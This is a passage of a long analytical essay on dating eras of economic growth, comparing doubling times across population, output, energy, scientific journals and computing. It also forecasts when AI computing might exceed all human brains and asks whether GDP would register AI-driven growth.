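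In their interpretation, societies first grow mainly in size until they reach a "Scale Threshold". They then mostly improve their records and money until they pass an "Information Threshold", after which they again grow mainly in size. A ruler who can't keep track of taxes and orders presumably can't hold a much larger territory.

Different regions were near the Scale Threshold at dates more than four thousand years apart, so it marks a stage of development rather than a date for the whole world. Upper Egypt was near it in about 3600 BC, the Paris Basin in about 400 BC, and Iceland and the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico in about 1000 CE. Dates for the Information Threshold also vary. Susiana, in what is now south-western Iran, was near it in about 3000 BC, and Upper Egypt in about 2100 BC. Egypt was politically fragmented by then, so it may have passed the threshold earlier and slipped back.

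These scores also cannot show a growth mode, because they are statistical composites without a natural zero and so have no meaningful doubling time. Seshat's compilers chose its variables with pre-modern societies in mind, and Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the most advanced societies may look alike only because they have reached the top of the scale. The study gives some reason to think that poor record-keeping once limited the size of states, but it does not show whether information processing grew faster after 1700.

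Morris's index continues to 2000. For its information-technology score, he estimated the share of people who could read and write at various levels, then multiplied the result by a factor for the speed and reach of the available media. He set that factor far higher for electronic media than for print, so the score is tiny in every earlier period and rises sharply in the twentieth century. As with De Long's adjustment for new goods, the direction of the change is surely right, but its size depends on a number the compiler chose.

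### Journals that doubled every fifteen years

Counting scientific journals requires no such factor. According to figures that Hanson takes from Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750. In the century before that, journals and scientific societies doubled roughly every 30 years. A break rule therefore dates the modern era to about 1750, although the series can't be extended much further back because there were no scientific journals before the 1660s.

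In 1750 the world economy took around a century to double, but the number of journals doubled every 15 years, a rate that world output reached two centuries later. Hanson interprets this to mean that we can recognise a new growth mode while it is still small, because it already grows at something like the future rate of the whole economy. In his sum of exponentials, the part that doubles every 15 years made up only about 0.3 per cent of output in 1750 and did not become the largest part until 1903. If journals really belonged to that part, they grew at the industrial rate about 150 years before it became the largest.

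Hanson suggests that the underlying change was in how knowledge spread. Seeds and tools had mostly passed between neighbours, but specialists began to learn from others in their field wherever they lived.

Hanson rightly calls the evidence weak. Price's doubling times depend on what he counted: 20 years for "important" discoveries, 15 for journals and 10 for American engineers. With that many measures to choose from, one was likely to come close to the model's answer. The CES model's doubling time of 6.3 years matches none of the three, so Hanson had to suppose that a still broader measure of scientific activity would fit. We also pick out journals with hindsight. An observer in 1750 would have struggled to tell them apart from fast-growing activities that were about to stall.

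### Two decades of data

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) contains the standard estimates of stored and transmitted data. It covers 60 analog and digital technologies from 1986 to 2007. To compare paper, film and hard disks, Hilbert and López converted everything to "optimally compressed" bytes, the smallest number of bytes that could hold the same content. The doubling times below follow from their growth rates.

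| Capacity | World total in 2007 | Growth per year, 1986–2007 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | 1.9 × 10^21 bytes received | 6% | 12 years |
| Storage | 2.9 × 10^20 bytes | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Two-way telecommunication | 6.5 × 10^19 bytes | 28% | 2.8 years |
| General-purpose computing | 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second | 58% | 1.5 years |

Over the same period, then, "information" doubled every 12 years if we mean television, or every 18 months if we mean computers. Hilbert and López add that computing grew nine times as fast as the world economy. That implies the economy grew by more than 6 per cent a year, so they presumably did not correct for inflation. Computing grew more than 16 times as fast as the real economy, which grew by about 3.5 per cent a year.

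A series that starts in 1986 can't show when an era began, but History of Information's *The Digital Age Begins* uses one to draw a boundary at 2002, the first year in which the world's digital storage exceeded its analog storage. That crossover is observable, but it marks a change of medium, and total storage could have grown at the same rate before and after it. Telecommunication made the same switch much earlier and has been mostly digital since 1990.

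Bytes are also a poor measure of useful information. In a passage of the article that Mother Jones (2011) reprinted, Hilbert and López compare the 2.4 × 10^21 bits in all the world's devices with the roughly 10^23 bits in one adult's DNA, which is about forty times as much. But nearly all of the DNA total consists of copies of the same genome, one in almost every cell.

### The price of a computation

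Machine computation is the strongest candidate for a separate growth mode. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, charts the cost of a standard computation from 1850 onwards as background to his tests for whether growth is about to accelerate. He writes that the cost fell by 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014, after inflation. He presumably means that a dollar bought 53 per cent more computation each year, a doubling every 1.6 years, because a literal 53 per cent annual fall would total 24 orders of magnitude and the axis of his chart spans only 16. His earlier article, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), found a major break in the trend around the Second World War.

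AI chips seem to have continued this trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a research institute's dashboard, shows their performance per dollar growing by 49 per cent a year since 2023, or doubling every 1.7 years. The period is short and progress was uneven, with almost no gain until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling as a new generation of chips took over. The two series also count different kinds of operation. Still, the evidence so far shows only one break in the price trend of computation, in the 1940s.

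### How much AI computing capacity is there?

The quantity of AI computing has grown much faster than its price has fallen. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains the conversion. It takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform, divides it by the H100's, and multiplies by the number of chips sold. ("8-bit" refers to the low precision of the numbers, which is enough for most AI work.)

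On this measure, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) gives 20.2 million for 31 March. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million.

The doubling time depends on whether we count the stock or new sales:

- Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the total stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every 7 months.
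- In 2025 alone, Epoch AI found that the stock tripled, which is a doubling every 7.6 months.
- The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every 9 months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold.

When sales grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, because recent sales make up most of it. So if sales keep growing at their current rate, the doubling time of the stock should lengthen to about 9 months. Since performance per dollar grows only 1.49-fold a year, buyers must be increasing their spending by nearly 70 per cent a year. If spending stayed flat, new capacity would double about every 20 months, much like general-purpose computing before 2007.

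These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's margins of error for individual chips and quarters typically span a factor of two. It counts delivered chips whether or not they are running, and it relies on specified performance that chips often fail to reach in practice. An error of a factor of two in the total would correspond to only nine months of growth.

AI chips are also only part of the world's computing. If general-purpose capacity had kept growing by 58 per cent a year after 2007, it would have reached about 3 × 10^22 instructions per second by early 2026. The stock of AI chips could perform about 4 × 10^22 8-bit operations per second at peak. An 8-bit operation does less than a typical instruction, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but on these figures AI chips have only recently become a large part of the total. Dating a new era from AI chips alone makes it seem to start abruptly,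 as would dating it from any other fast-growing part of computing.

### When would machines pass all human brains?

The crossover rule suggests a boundary at the date when machines can compute more than all human brains together. Finding that date requires an estimate of how many operations per second a brain performs. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations per second are more likely than not enough to match a brain's abilities, given the right software. Nordhaus puts the brain's capacity at around 10^18. Hilbert and López used a maximum of 10^17 nerve impulses per second.

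With 8.2 billion people, the low estimate gives

8.2 × 10^9 × 10^15 = 8.2 × 10^24 operations per second

for all human brains. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so 20.2 million of them perform 4 × 10^22. Brains were therefore ahead by a factor of about 205 in March 2026. A factor of 205 is 7.7 doublings, which at 9 months each take just under six years. On the high estimate, brains were ahead by a factor of 205,000, or 17.6 doublings.

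The next table applies two dating rules to the combined capacity of brains and AI chips. It assumes that chips keep doubling every 9 months and that the number of brains grows by 0.9 per cent a year.

| Operations per second per brain | AI chips as a share of all brains, March 2026 | Combined total grows twice as fast as brains alone | AI chips pass all brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 0.5% | 2027 | 2032 |
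| 10^17 | 0.005% | 2032 | 2037 |
| 10^18 | 0.0005% | 2034 | 2039 |

The thousandfold range in estimates for brains shifts each date by ten doublings, which take only seven and a half years because the assumed growth is so fast. If spending on chips stopped rising and only performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate, the crossover would come in about 2037 on the low estimate and 2055 on the high one.

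Electricity needs alone make the later dates in the table doubtful. On the low estimate, passing all brains would take about 4 billion H100s. Each draws up to 700 watts, so the chips would need almost 3 trillion watts, and whole data centres would need roughly twice that. The world generates about 3.5 trillion watts of electricity on average. The high estimate requires a thousand times more power than the low one. Newer chips use less power per operation, but efficiency would have to improve several hundredfold by 2039 just to bring the high estimate's requirement down to a few times the electricity the world generates today.

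### Do operations measure thinking?

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ partly because they measure different things. Carlsmith estimated how many operations would be enough to do what a brain does, if someone wrote the right program. Hilbert and López estimated how often nerve cells can fire. Nobody knows how many instructions one nerve impulse is equivalent to.

We could also measure people by the operations they can carry out on request. Hilbert and López calculate that one person working by hand would need 2,200 times the age of the universe to do what the world's general-purpose computers did in one second of 2007. That is about one operation every two and a half minutes. At this speed, all 8.2 billion of us could do about 55 million operations a second, which a good desktop computer could already beat in the 1990s. Machines therefore passed humanity in arithmetic decades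 ago. The choice of task changes the crossover date much more than the thousandfold disagreement about brains does.

The reverse mistake is to treat a fast machine as a mind. As Nordhaus puts it, computational speed "does not easily translate into human intelligence". The fastest supercomputer of 2016 performed 9.3 × 10^16 operations per second, and the record was growing by 82 per cent a year. Nordhaus expected it to reach his estimate of the brain's speed by 2017, although his growth rate implies about 2020. The first machine officially to do so, Frontier in Tennessee, arrived in 2022. It ran scientific simulations, and no one counted it as another person. On the low estimate of the brain's speed, an H100 computes as fast as two brains, but it can't hold a conversation without suitable software.

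Raw operations still have one advantage for dating eras. If each operation were always worth the same fraction of a brain, the size of that fraction wouldn't affect how fast machine capacity grows. We can say that AI computing doubled in 7 to 9 months without knowing what a brain can do. The fraction matters only when we add machines to brains, as the table above does, or ask when machines overtake brains.

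But the value of an operation changes over time. Better software, faster memory and better connections between chips all get more useful work from the same chip. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an index, published in November 2026, that accounts for memory and connections when comparing hardware for running AI models. Using this index, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw 8-bit capacity of the same stock of hardware grew 2.6-fold. These rates correspond to doubling times of about five and a half months and nearly nine months. Better software would add to this growth, so a count of operations probably understates how fast useful machine processing is growing.

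## Which boundaries survive a change of series?

Few of the boundaries dated so far appear in more than one series. In the table below, income and energy per person are for the leading region, and everything else is for the world. A range of dates means that different datasets or dating rules give different results.

| Series | Boundary | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Quality of the figures | Independent of the other series? |
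|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 8000–5000 BC | 23,000 years | 1,700 years | Poor | Yes |
| Population | 1700–1930s | 1,700 years | 34 years in the 1960s, 80 now | Good from about 1800 | Yes |
| World output | About 4700 BC | 230,000 years | 860 years | Poor | No, calculated from population |
| World output | 1780s–1850s | 860 years | 15 to 20 years | Fair from 1820 | Partly |
| Output per person | 1650s–1820s | 2,300 years, or no growth | 67 years, later 35 | Good for England | Mostly |
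| Energy per person | 6000 and 3000 BC, both disputed | 9,900 years | 3,900 years, then 2,200 | Poor | Partly, some figures come from incomes |
| Energy per person | 1600–1800 | No growth | About 77 years | Fair from 1800 | Partly |
| Information: journals | 1750 | 30 years | 15 years | Thin | Yes |
| Information: price of computing | 1940s | Much longer | 1.6 years | Good | Yes |

The two doubling times for foraging differ tenfold because one is an average over the last 15,000 years of the Ice Age and the other over two million years.

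Growth sped up at some point between 1600 and the 1850s in every series that covers those years, though the dates differ by up to two centuries. This agreement is some evidence that the speed-up was real, because the series don't all rest on the same data. English incomes and counts of scientific journals depend little, if at all, on estimates of world population.

The case for a boundary at the start of farming is much weaker. The boundary appears in population, and it appears in world output only because De Long calculated early output from population. Energy per person shows it if Morris is right about early farmers and Rome, but not if Malanima is right. Income doesn't show it. So only population clearly supports the boundary, and the population figures are poor.

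Other breaks appear in only one kind of series. The jump around 1950 appears in world totals but not in American income, and the break of the 1940s appears only in computing.

Growth also slowed around 1970, though lists of eras rarely include this slowdown. It isn't a new growth mode, but a break test would probably find it in three of the five series (population, world output and energy per person), and would find the start of farming in fewer.

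### Six measures of human welfare

All five series measure the size or power of an economy. Muehlhauser (2017), in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, instead asked what happened to people's lives. He looked for measures of well-being and empowerment with decent estimates of the world average going back thousands of years, and chose six: life expectancy at birth, GDP per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy capture per person, war-making capacity and political freedom. He concluded that life was awful by modern standards until the industrial revolution, and that most of the things we care about then improved enormously within a century or two. He worked at Open Philanthropy but presented these conclusions as personal guesses.

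On these six measures, the industrial revolution is the only boundary that matters, but the measures are not independent. The poverty rate depends largely on average income, and both energy capture and war-making capacity are parts of Morris's index. Only life expectancy and political freedom add new information. They can show when life changed, but they can't define a growth mode, because neither a lifespan nor the share of people who are free can keep doubling.

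Averages also hide the effect of farming. If farming raised the population from 4 million to 400 million but left people as poor as before, none of the six averages would change.

A blog post written in reply, *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), accepts that the improvement was huge but questions how sharp the turn was. Growth at a constant rate looks like a sudden turn on a chart with a linear scale. If a quantity grows by 2 per cent a year, the last hundred years always account for about 86 per cent of its current level, even if the rate has not changed for a thousand years. We therefore have to look at growth rates to find a boundary.

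### One accelerating curve

If growth rates rose smoothly all along, there may be no boundaries to find. The most careful attempt to describe history this way is Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. The core of his model is

growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*^*B*,

where *y* is world output and *s* is a constant. The exponent *B* determines how strongly growth depends on size. If *B* is zero, growth is a steady exponential. If *B* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, which is the hyperbola Kremer proposed for population. For any *B* above zero, growth accelerates and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

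Roodman added random shocks, whose effects carry forward into later growth, and a small constant for depreciation. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, he estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Kremer's estimate for population was 1.03.

Each time *y* doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^*B*. With Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for *B*, each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before, compared with 50 per cent in Kremer's model, where *B* is 1. If all doublings after the 19-year one that ended in 2019 followed the rule exactly, they would take 19 years in total with *B* at 1 and 41 years with Roodman's estimate, so output would become infinite in 2038 or 2060.

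The gap between the exponents of 0.55 and 1.03 must come from Roodman's different method and period rather than from the switch from population to output. When he fitted his model to population, he got almost the same exponent as for output.

| Series | *B* | Effect of one doubling on the growth rate | Median year of infinity (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 0.55 | 1.5 times faster | 2047 (8 years) |
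| World population | 0.56 | 1.5 times faster | 2175 (48 years) |
| World output per person | 1.70 | 3.2 times faster | 2028 (5 years) |
| French GDP per person | 0.95 | 1.9 times faster | 2065 (43 years) |

The exponents for output and population match, as expected for two series that are nearly the same before 1500. Forecasts based on them are more than a century apart because population growth has slowed sharply since the 1960s.

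The forecast of 2028 deserves no weight. Income hardly changed for most of history and then rose quickly, so the model fits it only with a very high exponent. But when the model is run from 10,000 BC with that exponent, the typical simulated history reaches infinite income before 6800 BC. Roodman himself considers the model better suited to total output, because societies invest total output rather than average income in further growth.

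Even for world output, the forecast depends on the data used. If Roodman uses every year after 1950 rather than one per decade, the median year becomes 2073. If he instead ends the data in 2000 and uses De Long's estimates, it becomes 2022.

### Where the curve fails

Open Philanthropy's plain-language account of this work shows that farming and industry appear as only small deviations from the trend when output and the time left until 2047 are both plotted on logarithmic scales. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plots doubling times against world output and also finds the industrial revolution almost exactly on trend, though it calls the analysis very crude. But growth rates on such charts vary a thousandfold, so a threefold error is barely visible.

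We can easily find such errors by putting Roodman's estimates back into his equation. The table compares the growth the equation implies at each date with actual growth over the following interval. Both are continuous rates from his data.

| Start of interval | Growth implied by the equation, per year | Actual growth, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.16% | 0.04% (to 1000) |
| 1700 | 0.40% | 0.52% (to 1820) |
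| 1820 | 0.56% | 0.84% (to 1870) |
| 1870 | 0.71% | 2.1% (to 1913) |
| 1950 | 1.7% | 4.6% (to 1960) |
| 1990 | 4.1% | 3.0% (to 2000) |
| 2010 | 6.0% | 3.5% (to 2019) |

Growth was slower than the curve in the first millennium, far faster from 1870, and slower again since 1990. Roodman confirmed the pattern with a formal test that, for each date, fitted the model only to earlier data and simulated what might come next. Output was at the 95th percentile of the simulations in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. If the model were right, the chance of three results in a row above the 90th percentile would be one in a thousand, though this overstates the evidence a little because we noticed the run only after seeing the results. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

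The same test can't settle whether farming was a break, because there are too few data points before 1500 for the model to give stable results. But another of Roodman's results suggests that something changed near the end of the Ice Age or earlier. When he started the series in one million BC, the fitted model gave a 98 per cent chance that humanity would never take off. Perhaps we were lucky, and only a population that took off could be here to fit the model. More plausibly, one set of parameters can't describe both a million years of near-stasis and ten thousand years of acceleration. Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BC, partly because he thinks language changed how ideas spread some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, so even his single curve has a boundary before its first data point.

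Roodman's data rule out a single steady exponential since 10,000 BC, but nobody who believes in growth modes proposes one. He didn't test his curve against a sequence of exponentials such as Hanson's, so his statistics don't show which of the two describes history better. *A note on historical economic growth* reasonably treats both as possible explanations of the fast modern phase.

### Did anything take off?

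Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, goes further and claims that the industrial revolution had no effect on population growth. His method uses one divided by population, which falls along a straight line over time if growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate is proportional to population. A take-off would bend that line sharply downwards.

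Nielsen found three straight stretches, from 10,000 to 500 BCE, from 500 to 1200 CE and from 1400 to 1950. He found no downward bend at the industrial revolution and concluded that the escape from stagnation is an illusion created by the shape of a hyperbola.

He is right that a hyperbola has no point where slow growth ends and fast growth begins. His curve also fits population after 1400 well. It implies growth of about 0.32 per cent a year in 1725, 0.47 per cent in 1825 and 0.67 per cent in 1887, compared with 0.33, 0.58 and 0.82 per cent in Kremer's figures for the surrounding periods. Growth in the nineteenth century was somewhat faster than the curve implies, but there was no sudden departure from it. Kremer also found no break at 1800 in his full sample. The modern boundary in population is therefore partly a matter of description, because the same figures can be described as a new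 mode or as the steep part of an old curve.

But Nielsen's stronger conclusion, that industry made no difference, doesn't follow from a smooth population total. For population to stay on a hyperbola, its growth rate must keep rising, and the extra people must be fed. New crops and land may have made this possible in the eighteenth century, and industry in the nineteenth.

Nielsen's own results also contain a large boundary. Between 500 BC and 500 CE, annual growth dropped from 0.25 to 0.06 per cent, and he needed a different curve afterwards. The first curve could not have continued, because it reaches infinity in about 100 BC. This break also falls where the estimates are especially uncertain. Nielsen calls the figures since the year 1 exceptionally good, on the grounds that independent estimates mostly agree within 10 per cent between 400 and 1850. But the compilers borrowed from one another,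 as Roodman also notes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are accurate.

*The unresolved mystery of the great divergence is solved* (Nielsen, 2016) extends the argument to income. Nielsen divides a hyperbola for GDP by one for population and finds the result follows Maddison's regional figures closely. He also denies that regional incomes diverged after 1800, arguing that all the curves eventually become nearly vertical and that poor regions are further behind on a similar path.

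How vertical a curve looks depends on the scale of the chart, and growth rates support a different conclusion. In the French series that Roodman uses, income was the same in 1700 as in 1500 and only 7 per cent higher in 1820, but it grew by 1 per cent a year over the next fifty years. England's growth rate also roughly quadrupled in the 1820s, on the trends fitted by Crafts and Mills. If two countries follow the same accelerating path a century apart, the ratio between their incomes rises as growth speeds up, which is what most people mean by divergence.

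So Nielsen has a fair case for population since 1400 but a poor one for income. Whether the industrial revolution was a break depends on which series is used.

### How fast would the next mode be?

The choice of series also has a large effect on forecasts. Hanson assumed that the speed-up at each past transition is a random draw from one distribution, so past speed-ups are samples of the next one. To forecast the next doubling time, he divided the present one by each past speed-up. If we use only the latest speed-up, this becomes

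next doubling time = (present doubling time)² / (previous doubling time).

The present doubling time appears twice in the formula, so doubling it makes the forecast four times as long. The next table applies the formula to each series.

| Series | Previous doubling time | Present doubling time | Speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output, CES fit | 909 years | 6.3 years | 144 | 16 days |
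| World output, sum of exponentials | 860 years | 15 years | 57 | 3 months |
| World output, measured 2000–2019 | 860 years | 19 years | 45 | 5 months |
| Population at its 1960s peak | 1,700 years | 34 years | 50 | 8 months |
| Population today | 1,700 years | 80 years | 21 | 3.8 years |
| Energy per person, from Morris | 2,200 years | 77 years | 29 | 2.7 years |
| Scientific journals | 30 years | 15 years | 2 | 7.5 years |
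| Output per person | Possibly no growth | 35 years | Undefined | None |

The forecasts range from about two weeks to seven and a half years, and each row of the table depends on further choices. For population, the farming era's doubling time could be anywhere from 1,100 to 2,000 years, which puts the forecast between seven months and a little over a year. For energy, the table omits the plateau between the year 1 and 1600, and including it would leave no speed-up on which to base a forecast. The same problem rules out income, because England's growth of 0.03 per cent a year before 1663 is indistinguishable from zero, and dividing by it could give a speed-up of almost any size.

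The population forecast is also physically impossible, because a population can't double in eight months when a pregnancy takes nine. Even at Stutz's upper limit of 10 per cent a year, doubling would take about seven years. The formula doesn't account for what it extrapolates, so we should be wary of the other rows too.

Hanson's forecasts changed with the model he fitted. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short announcement, Hanson (1998) expected the next doubling time to be between one month and four years. Two years later, the sum of exponentials gave 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past speed-up he used. The four-year figure comes only from including the unnamed 58-year mode, from which industry was a fourfold speed-up. Without that mode, the latest speed-up is 57-fold and the forecast falls to three months. His preferred CES model gave 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, and the abstract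 of the December 2000 version describes a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

The three figures in the CES result, which Hanson called remarkably precise, agree closely only if we accept the 6.3-year doubling time, which growth since 2000 does not support. They also come from only three transitions, and the one from animal brains to foraging compares two different quantities. That leaves the transitions to farming and to industry, and the speed-up at farming depends on two population estimates from before 10,000 BC.

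Two or three cases are too few to establish a range, even if Hanson's assumption is right. If past and future speed-ups are independent draws from the same distribution, the next is equally likely to rank anywhere among the past ones by size. The chance that it falls between the smallest and the largest is only 50 per cent with three past cases and about 33 per cent with two.

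## Could an AI-driven era begin without faster GDP growth?

The forecasts above assume that a faster era would show up in whichever series we extend. World output counts everything people produce, yet it could keep growing at the same rate while machines became vastly more capable, because of the way statisticians add different goods together.

### How chain-weighting works

Bread and computing have no common unit, so any total needs weights. The standard measure, chain-weighted real GDP, uses current spending. In an economy with only these two goods,

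growth of output = share of bread × growth of bread + share of computing × growth of computing,

where the shares are fractions of total spending.

Suppose people spend 98 per cent of their money on bread and 2 per cent on computing. Bread production grows by 1 per cent a year and computing by 50 per cent. Output then grows by 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50, or about 2 per cent a year. If the price of computing falls by about a third each year, its share of spending stays at 2 per cent and output keeps growing at the same rate. After 20 years people have 3,300 times as much computing, but output is only 48 per cent higher.

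Statisticians could instead value everything at the prices of the first year. Output would then be 68 times as high after 20 years and growing by 49 per cent a year, and almost all of the growth would come from computing. That would be a worse measure. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) imagines the oceans turning into orange juice. At the old price of juice, measured output would rise enormously, even though people would have gained only free juice.

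### Food and string quartets

Chain-weighting measures prosperity well if everyone has the same tastes and those tastes are homothetic, meaning that people divide their spending between goods in the same proportions however rich they are. Real tastes aren't homothetic, since the rich spend a smaller share of their money on food than the poor do. Trammell argues that without homothetic tastes, measured growth need not follow prosperity at all.

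His simplest case starts with an economy that makes only food, and its output grows by 5 per cent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once performances are common, their number grows by 1 per cent a year. People can get only so much satisfaction from either good in a day, so each extra unit is worth less to them than the last. Food becomes abundant faster than music, so its relative price falls and spending shifts to music. Output growth is an average of the two rates weighted by spending, so it falls towards 1 per cent.

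The next table shows how fast the change happens if the value of an extra unit falls with the square of the quantity, one of the cases his formula allows.

| Years after spending on the two goods is equal | Food's share of spending | Growth of output, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 27% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 2% | 1.1% |

Over that century, food production grows about 130-fold, but output grows only about fivefold. If nobody had invented the quartet, output would have grown 130-fold too, but people would have been worse off, with the same amount of food and no music. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) concludes more generally that real GDP can be higher by any factor in a world without the new good.

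Measured output also depends on the path the economy takes. If string quartets disappeared again, people would have only food, as they did before, but measured output would be lower than if quartets had never existed.

GDP still looks like a good guide to prosperity, because countries with higher GDP are nearly always better places to live, booms are better than recessions, and later centuries are better than earlier ones. Trammell shows that all three patterns could hold even if every invention slowed growth. He imagines a list of possible goods in which the first, food, grows by 5 per cent a year, the second by 5/2 per cent, the third by 5/3, and so on. An economy that invents only food grows by 5 per cent a year, while one that invents the first ten goods eventually grows by 0.5 per cent. The three patterns compare levels of GDP, so they do little to justify dating eras by its growth rate.

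Some new goods grow quickly. Semiconductors, for example, are newer than concerts and have grown far faster. But Trammell suggests that a burst of invention might hold growth down, because researchers have to divide their efforts among more goods, and because, where producers learn by doing, it may be harder to expand production of a prototype than of an established good.

### When every good explodes and GDP does not

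An earlier example, from Trammell (2025), *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, applies the argument to full automation. An economy makes a single good and grows by 2 per cent a year until a breakthrough automates all production and makes a second good possible. Output then grows by 30 per cent a year for 14 years, with all the extra capacity going into the second good. After that, productivity in the second good stops improving, while production of the first doubles every year.

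By then the first good receives only 1/67 of spending. That share stays constant because each doubling of the quantity halves the price people will pay per unit. GDP therefore grows by 100/67, or about 1.5 per cent a year, which is slower than before the breakthrough. Without the second good, GDP would have grown by 100 per cent. Measured by GDP, full automation would look like a 14-year boom followed by a mild slowdown, rather than a new growth mode.

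This example needs a good that stops improving. Trammell also has a model in which every good eventually becomes free. He arranges the goods in a continuous line by the date at which each will be free, and a good that will be free in *i* years costs *i* today. Satisfaction from any one good has an upper limit. With a fixed budget of 1/4, people take as much as they want of the free goods and spend their money only on goods that will be free within a year. For those goods,

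- the quantity bought is −ln *i*
- the share of spending is −4*i* ln *i* (strictly a density, since the line is continuous)
- the quantity grows at a rate of −1/(*i* ln *i*) a year.

When a good's share of spending is multiplied by its growth rate, everything cancels except the number 4. A good that is about to become free is growing extremely fast, but it receives so little spending that it adds no more to GDP growth than any other good. GDP therefore grows by a constant 400 per cent a year, even as the output of each good in turn explodes. The 400 is arbitrary, because the same model gives growth of 4 per cent a year if its time is measured in centuries rather than years.

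Books are a mild example of this. Anyone can download the *Canterbury Tales* as often as they like, so production of old books has in effect already exploded, but we spend our money on new books, which are still scarce.

Trammell tentatively suggests that a process like this helps explain why growth in the leading countries has been so steady. Malthusian growth mostly meant more people consuming the same few necessities, but since birth rates fell, growth has come mainly from new kinds of goods. He cites evidence that the spending shares of important goods have tended to rise as the goods became more abundant and then fall as people had enough of them. This pattern fits the mechanism but doesn't show that the mechanism would keep growth constant, and the exact cancellation in his model depends on formulas he picked to produce an extreme case. But if he is even partly right, we can't infer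 much about whether technology sped up from a century and a half of 2 per cent growth in American income.

### Why counting free software would not fix this

Complaints about GDP in the digital age are usually about value that consumers get without paying for it. Statisticians record what people pay, so they miss most of the value of a free product and part of the value of a new good priced well below what some buyers would have paid.

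Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, in *GDP-B*, propose a measure that counts these benefits (the B stands for "benefits"). In their experiments, people choose between keeping a product and giving it up for money, and the choices have real consequences. They have applied the method to Facebook and smartphone cameras. They can use these valuations to calculate a lower bound on what a new good adds to real growth (Brynjolfsson 2025, slides). De Long's fourfold adjustment for goods invented since 1800 was a much cruder attempt to solve a similar problem.

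Trammell thinks perfect surveys would solve the problem of new goods, but only if tastes were homothetic. His own examples contain no hidden benefit for surveys to find. In the automation example, the second good starts out just expensive enough that nobody buys any, so statisticians miss nothing when people begin to buy it. Growth slows because spending shifts between goods, and GDP-B would still weight each good's growth rate by its share of spending.

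Trammell and Jones try to avoid the problem by inferring welfare from how much money people accept for a small increase in their risk of death. Economists call the resulting figure the value of a statistical life. With some assumptions about saving,

growth of lifetime welfare = growth of the value of a statistical life + rate of impatience − interest rate.

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, one version gives 6.0 + 1.0 − 4.7, or 2.3 per cent a year. Trammell and Jones conclude that lifetime welfare may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas conventional methods show it about doubling. But if the right interest rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, welfare fell by more than half. We can't yet use this measure to date eras of growth, because the choice of interest rate can determine whether welfare rose or fell over eighty years.

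### Weak links

Growth could also stay slow if some necessary tasks are hard to automate. How much those tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio in which buyers use two things when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 1, spending shares stay the same when one thing gets cheaper, as with computing in the first example. If it is above 1, spending moves towards the thing that gets cheaper, and if it is below 1, towards the thing that stays scarce. Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration also depend on an elasticity of substitution.

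In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the American economy as a set of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which makes every task a weak link. The scarcest task limits output, even if the supply of all the others is unlimited.

They take the number from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which they consider an upper limit for substitution between tasks. A survey of those studies supports a mean of 0.3, though two recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Computers also fit the idea of weak links. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but computers' share of income in American business has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent.

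Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changed. With an elasticity of σ, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The table applies this to software, which is about 2 per cent of American GDP, and to cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti estimate at half of all pay, or a third of GDP.

| Elasticity | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
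|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

(Jones and Tonetti give 18 per cent instead of 19, apparently because of rounding.) These are one-off gains. At 2 per cent a year, an economy grows by 19 per cent in about nine years anyway.

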